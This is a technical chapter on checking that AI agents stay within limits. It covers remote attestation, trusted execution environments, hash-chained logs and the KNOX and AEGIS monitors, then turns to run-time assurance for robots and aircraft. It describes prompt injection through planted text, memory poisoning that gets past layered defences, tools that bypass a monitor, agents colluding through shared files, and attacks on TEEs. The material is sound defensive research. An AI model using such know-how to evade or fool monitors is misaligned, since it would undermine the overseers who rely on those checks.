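Standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE can help the hospital establish that a request for its schedule comes from the clinic's reminder agent. They don't show whether the clinic's monitor is running or which policy it applies. If the clinic's administrator had switched the monitor off yesterday, the agent would still log in today with the same credentials. Remote attestation can supply evidence of whether the monitor is running and which policy it applies.

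### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function, usually written H, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The string, called a hash, can therefore serve as a fingerprint for the file. If the hospital knows the hash of the approved version of the monitor, it can check any other copy by hashing it and comparing the two strings, without reading the code again. Engineers use the term "measurement" for the hash of the software a machine has loaded.

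Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash doesn't show who produced it, but a digital signature does. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a mathematically related public key. Software uses the private key and a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone alters the message, the check fails. The person checking also has to know whose public key it is, and can find out from a certificate, which is a signed statement of who or what a key belongs to. For example, a chip maker can certify that a key belongs to one of its processors. Makers often use one key to certify another, so the person checking may have to follow a chain of certificates up to a key they already trust.

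### Remote attestation step by step

*RFC 9334*, an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation and divides the work among three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to allow. In this case the attester is the clinic's server and the relying party is the hospital's scheduling service. The hospital can run the verifier itself or use an outside one.

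1. The server measures its software as it starts. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, before running it. The bootloader hashes the kernel before starting it, and the kernel can do the same for the monitor.
2. The verifier sends the server a nonce, which is a fresh random number.
3. The server's hardware signs the measurements and the nonce together, with a private key that stays inside the hardware.
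4. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates to the chip maker. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the expected values.
5. The verifier gives its result to the scheduling service, which releases the schedule or refuses.

In symbols, the hardware returns the measurements *M* and the signature Sign(*k*, *M* ‖ *n*), where *k* is its private key, *n* is the nonce and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end.

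Each program has to measure the next one because a tampered monitor that measured itself could report the hash of the genuine one. For the same reason, the earlier program must sign the result or store it where the later program can't change it.

Suppose the server ran the approved monitor on Monday, and on Tuesday an administrator replaced it with one that allows everything. The clinic can't resend Monday's signature, because it covers Monday's nonce. If the server signs Tuesday's nonce, the signature will also cover the new monitor's measurement, which doesn't match the expected value. The clinic could sign the old measurement with a key it made up, but no chip maker would have certified that key.

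Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for evidence to reach the verifier. In the passport model, the clinic's server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents it to the hospital, as a traveller presents a passport. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves repeated checks because the server can reuse the result with other hospitals, but the hospital has to decide how old a result it will accept.

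A measurement covers only what the server hashes. If the monitor reads its policy after it starts, from a file that nothing hashes, the clinic could rewrite the policy without changing the measurement. The clinic therefore has to include the policy in what the server measures. Rules that an operator can change during a run, such as the network rules in NVIDIA's OpenShell, need a new measurement after each change.

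Exact matching also causes false alarms. NVIDIA warns that some of its processors fail attestation after a routine repair that shuts off a faulty part of their memory. The repaired processors work normally, but older driver software doesn't recognise the changed measurement. A verifier's owner has to keep the list of expected values up to date, or the verifier will reject sound machines.

### Keeping the host out

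If the clinic rents its server from a cloud company, that company controls the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. An ordinary hypervisor can read or change a virtual machine's memory at any time, so whoever controls it could alter the monitor's decisions after the server has measured the monitor.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) blocks that route. It is a hardware-protected area whose code and data the rest of the machine can't read or change. A TEE protects the software inside it from the host, while the virtual machines that Anthropic and Microsoft use for their agents do the reverse.

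Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP can each protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. TDX hardware stops even the hypervisor from accessing the protected memory, as Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration* explains. SEV-SNP combines memory encryption with access control for the same purpose, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs, so the cloud company can stop the monitor. If that happens, the clinic's tools should refuse every call until the monitor is running again.

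The TEE can also produce a signed report containing the measurement of the virtual machine's code and initial state. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) notes that several verifiers can check the same report without trusting one another or the operator. The hospital and a health regulator could therefore each reach their own conclusion about the clinic's server.

A TEE doesn't separate the programs inside it from one another. If the clinic put the agent and the monitor in the same confidential virtual machine, it would still need a sandbox between them.

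Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory outside the main processor's protection. NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the trusted execution environment (TEE) to the GPU. In one supported arrangement, the operator assigns one GPU to each confidential virtual machine, and the two exchange encrypted data through a staging area called a bounce buffer. The GPU needs its own attestation, and NVIDIA runs online services that check a GPU's evidence, supply the expected values to compare it with, and report whether a certificate is still valid.

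Existing AI applications can run in confidential computing mode without changes, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). But the system is complex and proprietary, and NVIDIA discloses too little for outside researchers to examine it easily. The clinic's monitor is ordinary software that doesn't need a GPU. The hospital would need GPU attestation only if it wanted to know which model was reading its schedule, or to hide the schedule from the cloud company while the model worked on it.

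### Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation to protect users of Private Cloud Compute, a service it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The user's device is both the verifier and the relying party, and Apple's servers are the attesters.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how outsiders can tell which software serves a request. Apple enters the measurements of all the code on its servers in a public log, and can't remove an entry without detection. It also publishes the software, so researchers can check that a release matches its log entry and search it for faults. Before a device sends a request, it obtains the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. Apple could not secretly run a different version for one user, because the user's device would not send requests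 to a server running it.

Apple also tries to keep the measurement accurate while a server runs. A server accepts only code that Apple has signed, and the attestation covers all of it. Administrators have no remote command line they could use to add more code, even during an emergency.

The device doesn't wait for anyone to inspect a release. Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish the software after logging its measurements, so a server may handle requests with code that no outsider has seen. If that code leaked data, researchers could discover it later, and Apple couldn't deny having approved the release because its measurements would be in the log. Apple publishes the source code of only some security-critical parts, so researchers have to study the rest in compiled form, which is slower.

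In June 2026, Apple began to extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, on servers with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the design adds other safeguards to TEEs. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent makers, so a key stolen from one of them would not be enough to fake it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple built open-source host software for these servers, so outsiders can inspect it.

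### Evidence of what happened later

Attestation normally describes the software that a server launched. Birkholz and colleagues caution that a machine may measure its software at startup and sign the result much later. The nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The server's state can also change immediately after it signs. If an attacker took control of the clinic's monitor through a bug while it was running, the server could keep signing the measurement it took at launch.

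Evidence of later events has to come from a record that the monitor keeps as it works. If the clinic stored that record in an ordinary file, it could delete an embarrassing line. A hash-chained log exposes the deletion, because the monitor includes the previous hash whenever it computes the next one:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the record of action *i*, cᵢ is the value of the chain after that action, and c₀ is a fixed starting value.

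Suppose the clinic's agent takes three actions one afternoon:

- m₁: It lists tomorrow's appointments.
- m₂: It sends patient 4411's reminder to a number that turns out to be a stranger's.
- m₃: It sends patient 4412's reminder to the correct number.

The monitor computes the chain, signs c₃ and sends it to the hospital. The clinic then deletes m₂, hoping nobody will learn about the stranger.

| | Original log | Log without m₂ |
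|---|---|---|
| After the appointments are listed | c₁ = H(c₀ ‖ m₁) | c₁ = H(c₀ ‖ m₁) |
| After the misdirected reminder | c₂ = H(c₁ ‖ m₂) | – |
| After the correct reminder | c₃ = H(c₂ ‖ m₃) | c₃′ = H(c₁ ‖ m₃) |

When the hospital asks for the log, it recomputes the chain from the two remaining records and gets c₃′, which doesn't match the c₃ it already has, because c₃ depended on c₂, which depended on the deleted record. To hide the deletion, the clinic would have to find other records that lead to the same c₃, and there is no practical way to do that. The final value would also change if the clinic kept m₂ but altered the phone number in it, or swapped the two reminders.

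The hospital can detect this only because it has its own copy of c₃. If the clinic held the only copy and could also get c₃′ signed, the shortened log would pass every check. The clinic could also delete anything recorded since the monitor last sent out a value without being detected, so the monitor should send values often.

The chain doesn't show that the monitor recorded every action, or did so correctly. That depends on the monitor's code and on whether the agent has another route to its tools. The hospital therefore needs to know which software wrote the log. It can check this if the monitor signs each value with a key that exists only inside the attested TEE. Duddu and colleagues chain the records of an agent's actions in KNOX. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "behavioral attestation" for signed evidence of what an agent does as it runs.

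### What a valid attestation leaves open

Software with flaws can still pass attestation. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Apple paid the researcher Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for a flaw in Private Cloud Compute. A mistake in a check at server startup let him write files with the highest privileges and send data connected with users' AI requests to his own machine. A device can compare measurements with the log to confirm that it has reached Apple's approved software, but this mistake was in Apple's own system. The log and the published software make it easier for outsiders to look for such flaws, and Apple pays them to do so.

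The hospital can ask the clinic for the policy file, hash it and check that the result matches the attested value, but it still has to judge whether the rules are good.

The same is true of a model. If the clinic's TEE measured the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, the hospital could confirm that nobody had swapped in a different model. It would not learn whether the model tells patients the truth or follows instructions that a stranger has planted in a booking form, because any such weakness would already be part of the model it expected.

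Attestation may not establish which server is at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the standard method of encrypting internet connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented a relay attack, in which a client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

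The hospital can reduce this kind of confusion by keeping a list of the particular servers it accepts. A maker's certificate shows only that a chip is genuine. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit its own laptops to its network but not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The list alone doesn't stop a relay, though, because the evidence in a relay comes from a genuine server.

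### Trusting the chip and the building

When the hospital accepts a chip maker's certificate, it trusts the maker to have designed the chip well and protected its keys in the factory. An attacker who obtained those keys could forge validly signed evidence for any software. Outsiders can test some of this. Google and Intel spent five months in 2025 reviewing TDX, and they found and patched five vulnerabilities, according to Windows Report. The hospital also depends on the software that checks the attestation. In August, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in its library for verifying TDX attestations. The library could return too little detail for a customer to judge a server's security.

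Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* and The Hacker News report that researchers broke guarantees of current trusted execution environments (TEEs) in 2025 and 2026, often with physical access to the server but sometimes with only control of its host software.

Chip makers' replies depend largely on whether an attack needs physical access. Intel (2025) points out that it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. The encryption gives limited secrecy against someone who can tamper with the hardware, and it doesn't stop that person from altering memory or restoring old contents. Some newer Intel processors have an optional mode that helps against certain attacks of this kind. Intel kept to its position in *TEE.fail* (2025), after researchers extended one attack to newer machines. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through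 DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise puts physical attacks outside what SEV-SNP is meant to resist, and AMD plans no fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for a different physical attack, although AMD considered that one out of scope too.

AMD does issue updates for flaws that an attacker can exploit through the host's software. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists attestation values alongside the fixes, so a verifier can reject servers that report older versions. For another flaw, SecurityWeek reports that a confidential virtual machine can check the attestation report to confirm that the server has the fix. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to researchers who inferred private data from a program's pattern of memory use. Intel says programmers can avoid such patterns in software inside the TEE by following its guidance.

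Intel advises relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. This matters a great deal to the hospital if the clinic keeps the server in its own back office, because the hospital doesn't want to rely on the clinic's word and the clinic's staff could open the server at any time. A server at a large cloud company would give better evidence, since the clinic's staff couldn't touch it. The hospital would then depend on the cloud company's guards and locks, and would need to know that the server was in that company's building. Intel notes that a platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying the certificates it holds for them.

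Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may still get into a few of its servers. It inspects each server's parts before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. It also hides the user's identity from the system that chooses servers, and encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. An attacker who controlled one server could read a small share of all requests, but couldn't direct a particular person's requests to it.

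## How do sandboxes, rules and attestation work together in one system?

A hospital that has verified the clinic's server knows which monitor and policy the server loaded. It still needs the monitor to check every action, a sandbox to keep the agent from bypassing the monitor, and a log of what happens after the verification. KNOX, a prototype by Duddu and colleagues, puts all of these inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). The prototype is meant for regulators who want to test an agent before it goes on sale, and its requirements come from the EU's AI Act.

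### What the AI Act asks for

The Act uses "sandbox" differently from engineers. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company tests its AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a public authority. The Act requires "appropriate safeguards" but does not specify which technology to use. A company that wanted to sell the clinic's reminder agent across Europe could test it in a regulatory sandbox first.

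ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* gives the current text of the main article. The authority must write an exit report on the tests and their results, and must give the company written proof of its successful activities on request. Authorities that later check the product must count both documents in its favour. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for harm to third parties.

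Duddu and colleagues derive four requirements from the Act:

- *Compliance*: the agent obeys the relevant laws and keeps to the user's task.
- *Confidentiality*: regulators can do their checks without seeing the model's weights.
- *Attestability*: the system produces tamper-resistant evidence of what the agent did, which regulators in several countries can check independently.
- *Scalability*: the system works for one agent or several, and for one task or many.

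Parts of this list go further than the law. KNOX produces evidence for the company to give the authority, but the written proof in Article 57 is a document that the authority issues to the company. The researchers also quote a passage of Article 78 about protecting information that authorities have "obtained", including trade secrets and source code. That wording suggests that authorities will hold some secrets, but KNOX never gives them the weights. This may make companies more willing to take part, though an authority that wanted to study the model itself would get only a hash.

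Article 57 requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, and the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes* describes testing in one as an option for companies. Duddu and colleagues also write that regulations require companies to use these sandboxes, but neither source supports this.

Each EU member state, alone or with others, must have a regulatory sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the deadline from August 2026. It also allows the EU's AI Office to run a sandbox for the systems it supervises, many of which are built on a general-purpose model from the same developer. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox when lawmakers provisionally agreed on the delay in May 2026.

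The Commission also has to adopt common rules for running the sandboxes. It had not done so by 1 April 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation* reports that, under the draft, the written proof and exit report would not have the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, a company's formal statement that its product meets the rules. Even a flawless record from KNOX would therefore support a company's case that its product complies, but would not be enough to establish it.

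### Writing the policy first

KNOX uses separate models for planning and acting. The planner receives the user's request but none of the tools' output. The executor carries out the plan and reads that output, so only the executor is exposed to any instructions an outsider has planted in it.

For each request, the planner writes a policy that Duddu and colleagues call an attested policy manifest. It contains the expected tool calls in order, *T* = ⟨*e*₁, …, *eₙ*⟩, and four kinds of rule:

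- The executor may make only the planned calls, with the planned arguments and in the planned order.
- The tools may use only the system calls, folders and resources that the planned calls need.
- Any disclosure of data must comply with the privacy laws that apply.
- The run must stop if it reaches a limit, such as a maximum time, or if somebody outside sends a stop signal.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a report and email the summary to an auditor. The plan has two calls: a command that summarises the file and an email to the auditor's address. The policy allows network connections because the email tool needs them. For a request that needs neither the network nor a command line, the kernel would block any attempt to open a connection or start another program.

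The planner runs inside the TEE, which signs the policy together with the request that led to it, so a company can't swap in a looser policy afterwards. But a language model writes the policy, which makes the model part of the trusted computing base. Some other designs keep all models out of it.

KNOX also assumes that the user's request contains no malicious instructions. A prompt like the one in Anthropic's exercise with Claude Code could lead the planner to write the attacker's step into the policy. The monitor would then accept that step as part of the plan, though the privacy check might still catch it.

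### Three exact checks and a judge

The executor proposes one tool call at a time, and the monitor compares its hash with the hash of the next planned call. If α is the proposed call and *eⱼ* the expected one, the monitor requires

H(α) = H(*eⱼ*).

If the hashes match and the other rules allow the call, the tool runs and the monitor moves on to *eⱼ*₊₁. If the executor changes the auditor's address or sends the email before making the summary, the hashes differ and the monitor blocks the call. The stop rule is also exact, since a program can check whether a time limit has passed.

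The monitor can't observe what a tool's program does once it starts, so a faulty or hijacked tool could open a file that isn't in the plan. KNOX therefore also confines the executor's process with seccomp, Landlock and resource limits, the Linux restrictions that many agent sandboxes use. It sets these restrictions separately for each request.

KNOX uses a language model to decide whether a disclosure is legal, because the answer depends on context. The monitor first describes the disclosure by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is sent. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital's agent sends a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment. If the recipient were a marketing company, the legal answer could change even if the other four facts stayed the same.

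The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, compares this description with the text of the EU's general privacy law, GDPR, or the US health privacy law, HIPAA, and answers "compliant", "non-compliant" or "not applicable". The monitor blocks the action only if the answer is "non-compliant". A "not applicable" answer requires manual review, but the action still goes ahead, so the judge can let a violation through by wrongly deciding that the law doesn't cover the action.

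### A record that regulators can share

KNOX records every proposed action, check and verdict as a numbered entry in a hash chain. When several agents share a job, the record splits into branches, and a separate hash covers how the branches fit together. Without this hash, a company might remove one agent's whole branch unnoticed. The TEE then signs this hash and the final value of the chain.

A regulator checks the finished record in five steps:

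1. It verifies the hardware signatures from the Intel and NVIDIA chips.
2. It recomputes the chain and compares the result with the signed value.
3. It checks that each model's output carries the hash of the weights the company declared.
4. It confirms that every permitted call matches the plan, and that every failed check led to a block.
5. It checks that every agent the planner started has exactly one branch.

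The record contains only a hash of the weights, so the regulator can confirm that the company used the same model throughout but can't copy the model. The checks also work offline, so authorities in France and Poland could examine the same file without contacting the company's server.

Most defences against prompt injection are designed to let the agent finish its job after an attack. KNOX just blocks the forbidden action, because a regulator mainly needs to know how often the agent tried something it shouldn't. Duddu and colleagues suggest that an authority could approve an agent only if the share of its actions that are blocked stays below some threshold. That share would depend heavily on which attacks the authority chose to test.

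### How the checks performed

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. They took 40 toolkits, with 333 tools in total, from InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark. Each toolkit is a service such as Gmail or Slack. They turned the tools' written descriptions into working functions that return placeholder answers, then built 400 information flows as test cases, ten for each toolkit. The privacy test used only 150 flows, half of them violations, from the 15 toolkits that can send data to an outsider.

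Three models each served as the executor, in set-ups ranging from one agent with one task to six agents with six tasks. The judge was the same throughout.

| Check | How KNOX decides | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned tool calls | Exact match | 100% | 100% |
| System calls the monitor can see | Exact match | 100% | 100% |
| Stop conditions | Exact match | 100% | 100% |
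| Privacy law, with Llama-3.1-8B | Model's judgment | 100% | 96% |
| Privacy law, with Gemma-3-12B | Model's judgment | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Privacy law, with Ministral-3-14B | Model's judgment | 100% | 90% |

The perfect scores show that the code works as designed, which is unsurprising because two different calls have different hashes. They don't measure how often a planner would write the right plan for a real customer.

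With Gemma, the judge let through nearly one in five illegal disclosures. The researchers conclude that the monitor "prevents any deviation across all models and workloads", which fits the exact checks but not this result. The percentages cover only the flows in which the executor sent protected data, so some may be based on far fewer than 75 cases.

A separate test of 100 forbidden actions shows why the monitor needs a sandbox. The monitor alone stopped 74% of them. It stopped every action that passed through it, but only 48% of those that came from inside a running tool. With the kernel's restrictions also in place, KNOX stopped all 100.

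With all four checks on, producing the evidence added 0.02 to 0.08% to the running time of a single agent, and at most 0.42% when several agents worked in parallel. The hardware signature takes about 4 milliseconds, and KNOX needs only one for the whole record.

These figures leave out some of KNOX's overhead. Running models inside a TEE adds its own overhead, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks. The figures also seem to count the judge's thinking time as part of the normal running time. Before the added evidence, runs took 29 to 231 seconds in the privacy test and 6 to 117 seconds in the test of planned calls, though the tasks also differed.

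### Gaps in the evidence

KNOX sets the kernel's restrictions for each request, after the virtual machine has started, so the hardware signature doesn't directly show that the kernel installed them. A regulator can see which restrictions the signed policy required but must trust that KNOX's software applied them. Duddu and colleagues propose adding the installed restrictions to the measurements but leave this for future work. Elsewhere they write that a regulator can confirm offline that the kernel enforced the policy, which is more than their evidence supports.

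This gap matters more because the executor and the monitor run in the same confidential virtual machine, so the monitor probably depends on those restrictions to protect it from a hijacked tool.

Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks by anyone with physical access to the server. They acknowledge recent attacks that read secrets from a server's memory, and say KNOX's guarantees would hold once chip makers have defences against them. Until then, a regulator has the same reason as the hospital to ask where the server is. Someone who controls the host might also learn about the model or the task from the timing of the agent's actions, which KNOX does not hide.

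The exact plan can also block harmless actions. When the clinic asks its agent to remind tomorrow's patients, the planner can't know their patient numbers until the agent has listed the appointments. The monitor's rule requires every argument to match the plan, so a strict version would block the reminders. Sapien, which also has a model write a policy for each task, handles such cases better because its rules can refer to earlier results. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless actions and consider this tolerable in a regulator's test, but it would be much less tolerable in a working clinic.

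The privacy check covers only a small part of what a European regulator would want to know. Under Article 57, authorities must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. KNOX's judge checks only whether someone may disclose certain data, and one of the two laws it uses is American.

### Watching behaviour on a supercomputer

A system can avoid a rigid plan by setting boundaries and letting the agent choose its steps within them. AEGIS, which Li and colleagues describe in *Attestation is All You Need*, does this for agents on supercomputers. Many research groups share a supercomputer and its storage. An agent that analyses one project's genetic data often has its user's access to other projects too, so a planted instruction could make it copy those projects' files without breaking any ordinary permission.

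AEGIS gives each job a profile that lists the files, websites and tools the agent may use, how much data it may send, and whether it may exchange data with other agents. The user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model draft it from the task description. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number so that nobody can substitute a looser one.

AEGIS records the agent's file access, network connections and program starts through probes in the kernel of each computer in the cluster. It signs a summary every second and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to files, suspend the job, or end the job and cancel the credentials.

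The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another soon reads it, the verifier can flag a possible hidden exchange, even when each agent looks harmless on its own.

Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack three times each on a real machine. Two used text planted in shared files or temporary folders, one used a compromised tool, and one used two cooperating agents. AEGIS detected all twelve attempts, typically after half a second. The researchers then replayed the attacks against simpler defences. Monitoring outgoing data, auditing file access and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four, and a monitor that judged each agent separately caught none.

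They also switched off AEGIS's more specialised checks one at a time: its limits on data volume, its detection of sensitive files, its comparison between agents and its list of known attack patterns. Each time, AEGIS missed exactly one of the four attacks. A policy that only listed permitted folders missed all four. The result is tidy partly because the researchers designed the checks and the attacks together, and four attacks are too few to estimate how AEGIS would do against others. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six ordinary workflows, but those contained only 42 actions.

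The central verifier used about 0.04% of the machine's processor time. The probes add more overhead when an agent handles many files. In a stress test that only read files, they increased the running time by 28%, which Li and colleagues treat as a worst case.

AEGIS usually acts after the first forbidden step, whereas KNOX's monitor checks a tool call before it runs. In the tests on the real machine, the agents typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. That is a trivial part of a genetic dataset, but 50 bytes is enough to hold a password or a patient's diagnosis.

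AEGIS also relies on an uncompromised kernel, because an attacker who controlled the kernel could supply false observations for AEGIS to sign. And if a profile is too permissive, the agent can do harm while staying within it, so Li and colleagues want a person to review profiles wherever the stakes are high.

### Adding one layer at a time

KNOX and AEGIS each show that a combination can work, but not how much attestation adds to a system that already has good rules. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, tried to measure this by adding protections in stages. Their full system carries out a request *x* only if

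*A*(*x*) ∧ *P*(*x*) ∧ *V*(*x*) ∧ (*R*(*x*) ≤ τ).

*A* means the credential is genuine, *P* means the request satisfies the policy, and *V* means the machine that would run the action passes attestation. *R* is a risk score from 0 to 100, and τ is the highest score the operator accepts.

The researchers generated 2,000 artificial requests, of which 1,093 were attacks. Of the rest, 555 were requests that the system ought to permit. With τ set at 75, the results were:

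| Protection | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for each role | 737 (67.4%) | 0 |
| The same, plus a ban on reaching other organisations' data | 790 (72.3%) | 0 |
| Full policy and risk score | 815 (74.6%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Full policy, plus credential check | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Full policy, plus attestation check | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Full policy, plus both checks | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |

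Most of the improvement over plain permissions came from one simple rule, which kept each organisation's agents away from other organisations' data. It blocked 53 more attacks without refusing any legitimate requests. The rest of the policy blocked another 25 attacks but also refused 26 legitimate requests. An operator could reasonably adopt the first rule at once and consider the others more carefully.

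The credential and attestation checks caught the same eight attacks because the generator had paired every bad credential with a tampered machine. Ali and colleagues then made the two faults independent and repeated the test on ten sets of requests. Of the 92 attacks that got past the policy, the credential check caught 61, the attestation check caught 58, and the two together caught all 92. A forged credential can accompany an otherwise ordinary request, so rules about the request itself won't detect it.

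The attestation was simulated in software, without a TEE. A program used a secret key to compute a code from the machine's supposed measurement, and the checker recomputed the code with the same key. The step that represented a sandbox didn't confine anything. The experiment therefore shows what a system can do with a trustworthy attestation result, but not how hard such a result would be to fake. The small gain depends on the mix of attacks, since only 101 of the 1,093 involved compromised credentials and the policy alone stopped 93 of those.

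Even with every layer on, 57.9% of attempts to plant false information in an agent's memory succeeded, as did 46.6% of prompt injections. These requests used a permitted tool on permitted data, and only the risk score indicated a problem. With τ lowered to 60, the policy and risk score blocked 83.0% of all attacks but refused 18.6% of legitimate requests. The requests were artificial and one component of each risk score was random, so these rates are weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed.

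Ali and colleagues also tried two fixed rules on AgentDojo. An agent could send something only to a destination that appeared in the user's request or the organisation's directory, and it could take a high-risk action, such as a deletion, only if the request contained a matching word. They replayed the benchmark's recorded tool calls as if the agent had obeyed every planted instruction. The rules blocked 523 of the 588 attacks that needed to change or send something and allowed every necessary call in 91 of 97 ordinary tasks.

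Some attacks that got through sent a harmful link to a real colleague, whose address was in the directory. Five of the six ordinary tasks that failed required the agent to invite someone whose address it had to find on a web page. An exact plan like KNOX's would block the unplanned message, whatever it contained. It would also block the five invitations, because the planner couldn't know the addresses in advance.

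## How are limits on robots and vehicles enforced?

When a monitor like KNOX's blocks an email, the email stays unsent, but a moving machine keeps moving while its monitor checks a command. Suppose the clinic bought a wheeled robot to carry medicines along a corridor. If the monitor blocked a bad steering command without replacing it, the robot would keep following the previous command. At 2 metres per second, it would travel 20 centimetres in the first 100 milliseconds.

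The monitor therefore needs to substitute a safe command within milliseconds. Stopping is not always safe. A car or a hovering drone can come to rest, but an ordinary aeroplane has to keep flying, for instance in a safe circle (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). The monitor also has less reliable information than a check on an email, which can read the recipient's exact address. A robot has to estimate its distance from a person using sensors that can be slow, dirty or broken.

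### The Simplex architecture

Engineers worked on this problem long before language models. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) aimed to let factories change their control software without risking a shutdown. Factories often ran the same program on several computers and acted on the majority result. This protected them from a broken computer but not from a bug, since every copy had the same one. It also made upgrades awkward, because an improved program on a minority of the computers would be outvoted, while a faulty program on the majority would bring the system down.

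The Simplex architecture pairs a simple safety controller, which engineers understand thoroughly, with a complex controller that performs better but that nobody can fully verify. The complex controller can communicate with the rest of the system only through the unit that contains the safety controller, which puts that unit in the position of a reference monitor.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how such a system handles each command:

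1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the machine would be in after carrying it out.
3. If the safety controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise the safety controller issues its own command instead.

The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows all others, as Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. It doesn't need to assess whether a proposed command is a good one.

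The safety controller has to take over while it can still succeed. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's lecture slides on a later paper by Sha, compares a late switch to braking just before a car hits a wall. Engineers therefore work out a recovery region, the set of states from which the safety controller can bring the machine back without breaking a limit on the way. They can calculate this region in advance for some machines. For others, the monitor simulates the safety controller at each step and checks that the simulated machine reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better for complicated machines, but that the forecast becomes more sensitive to errors the further ahead the monitor simulates.

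Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, an upright rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited audiences to put bugs in the control software while it ran, and report that the bugs could not degrade the control. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. Sha sees the same principle in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one derived from the 747's. Under the sophisticated controller, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

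Sha lists three properties engineers have to verify. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component, the simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the designers assumed could occur. The first resembles Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof. Anderson did not require the monitor to meet deadlines, because opening a file a second late does no harm.

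### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. It can also protect a machine from a human controller. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

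The requirements for that system ranked "do no harm" first and "do not interfere" second, ahead of preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues call this order critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. To find out when a pull-up would feel unnecessary, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They concluded that the system could intervene without annoying pilots if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

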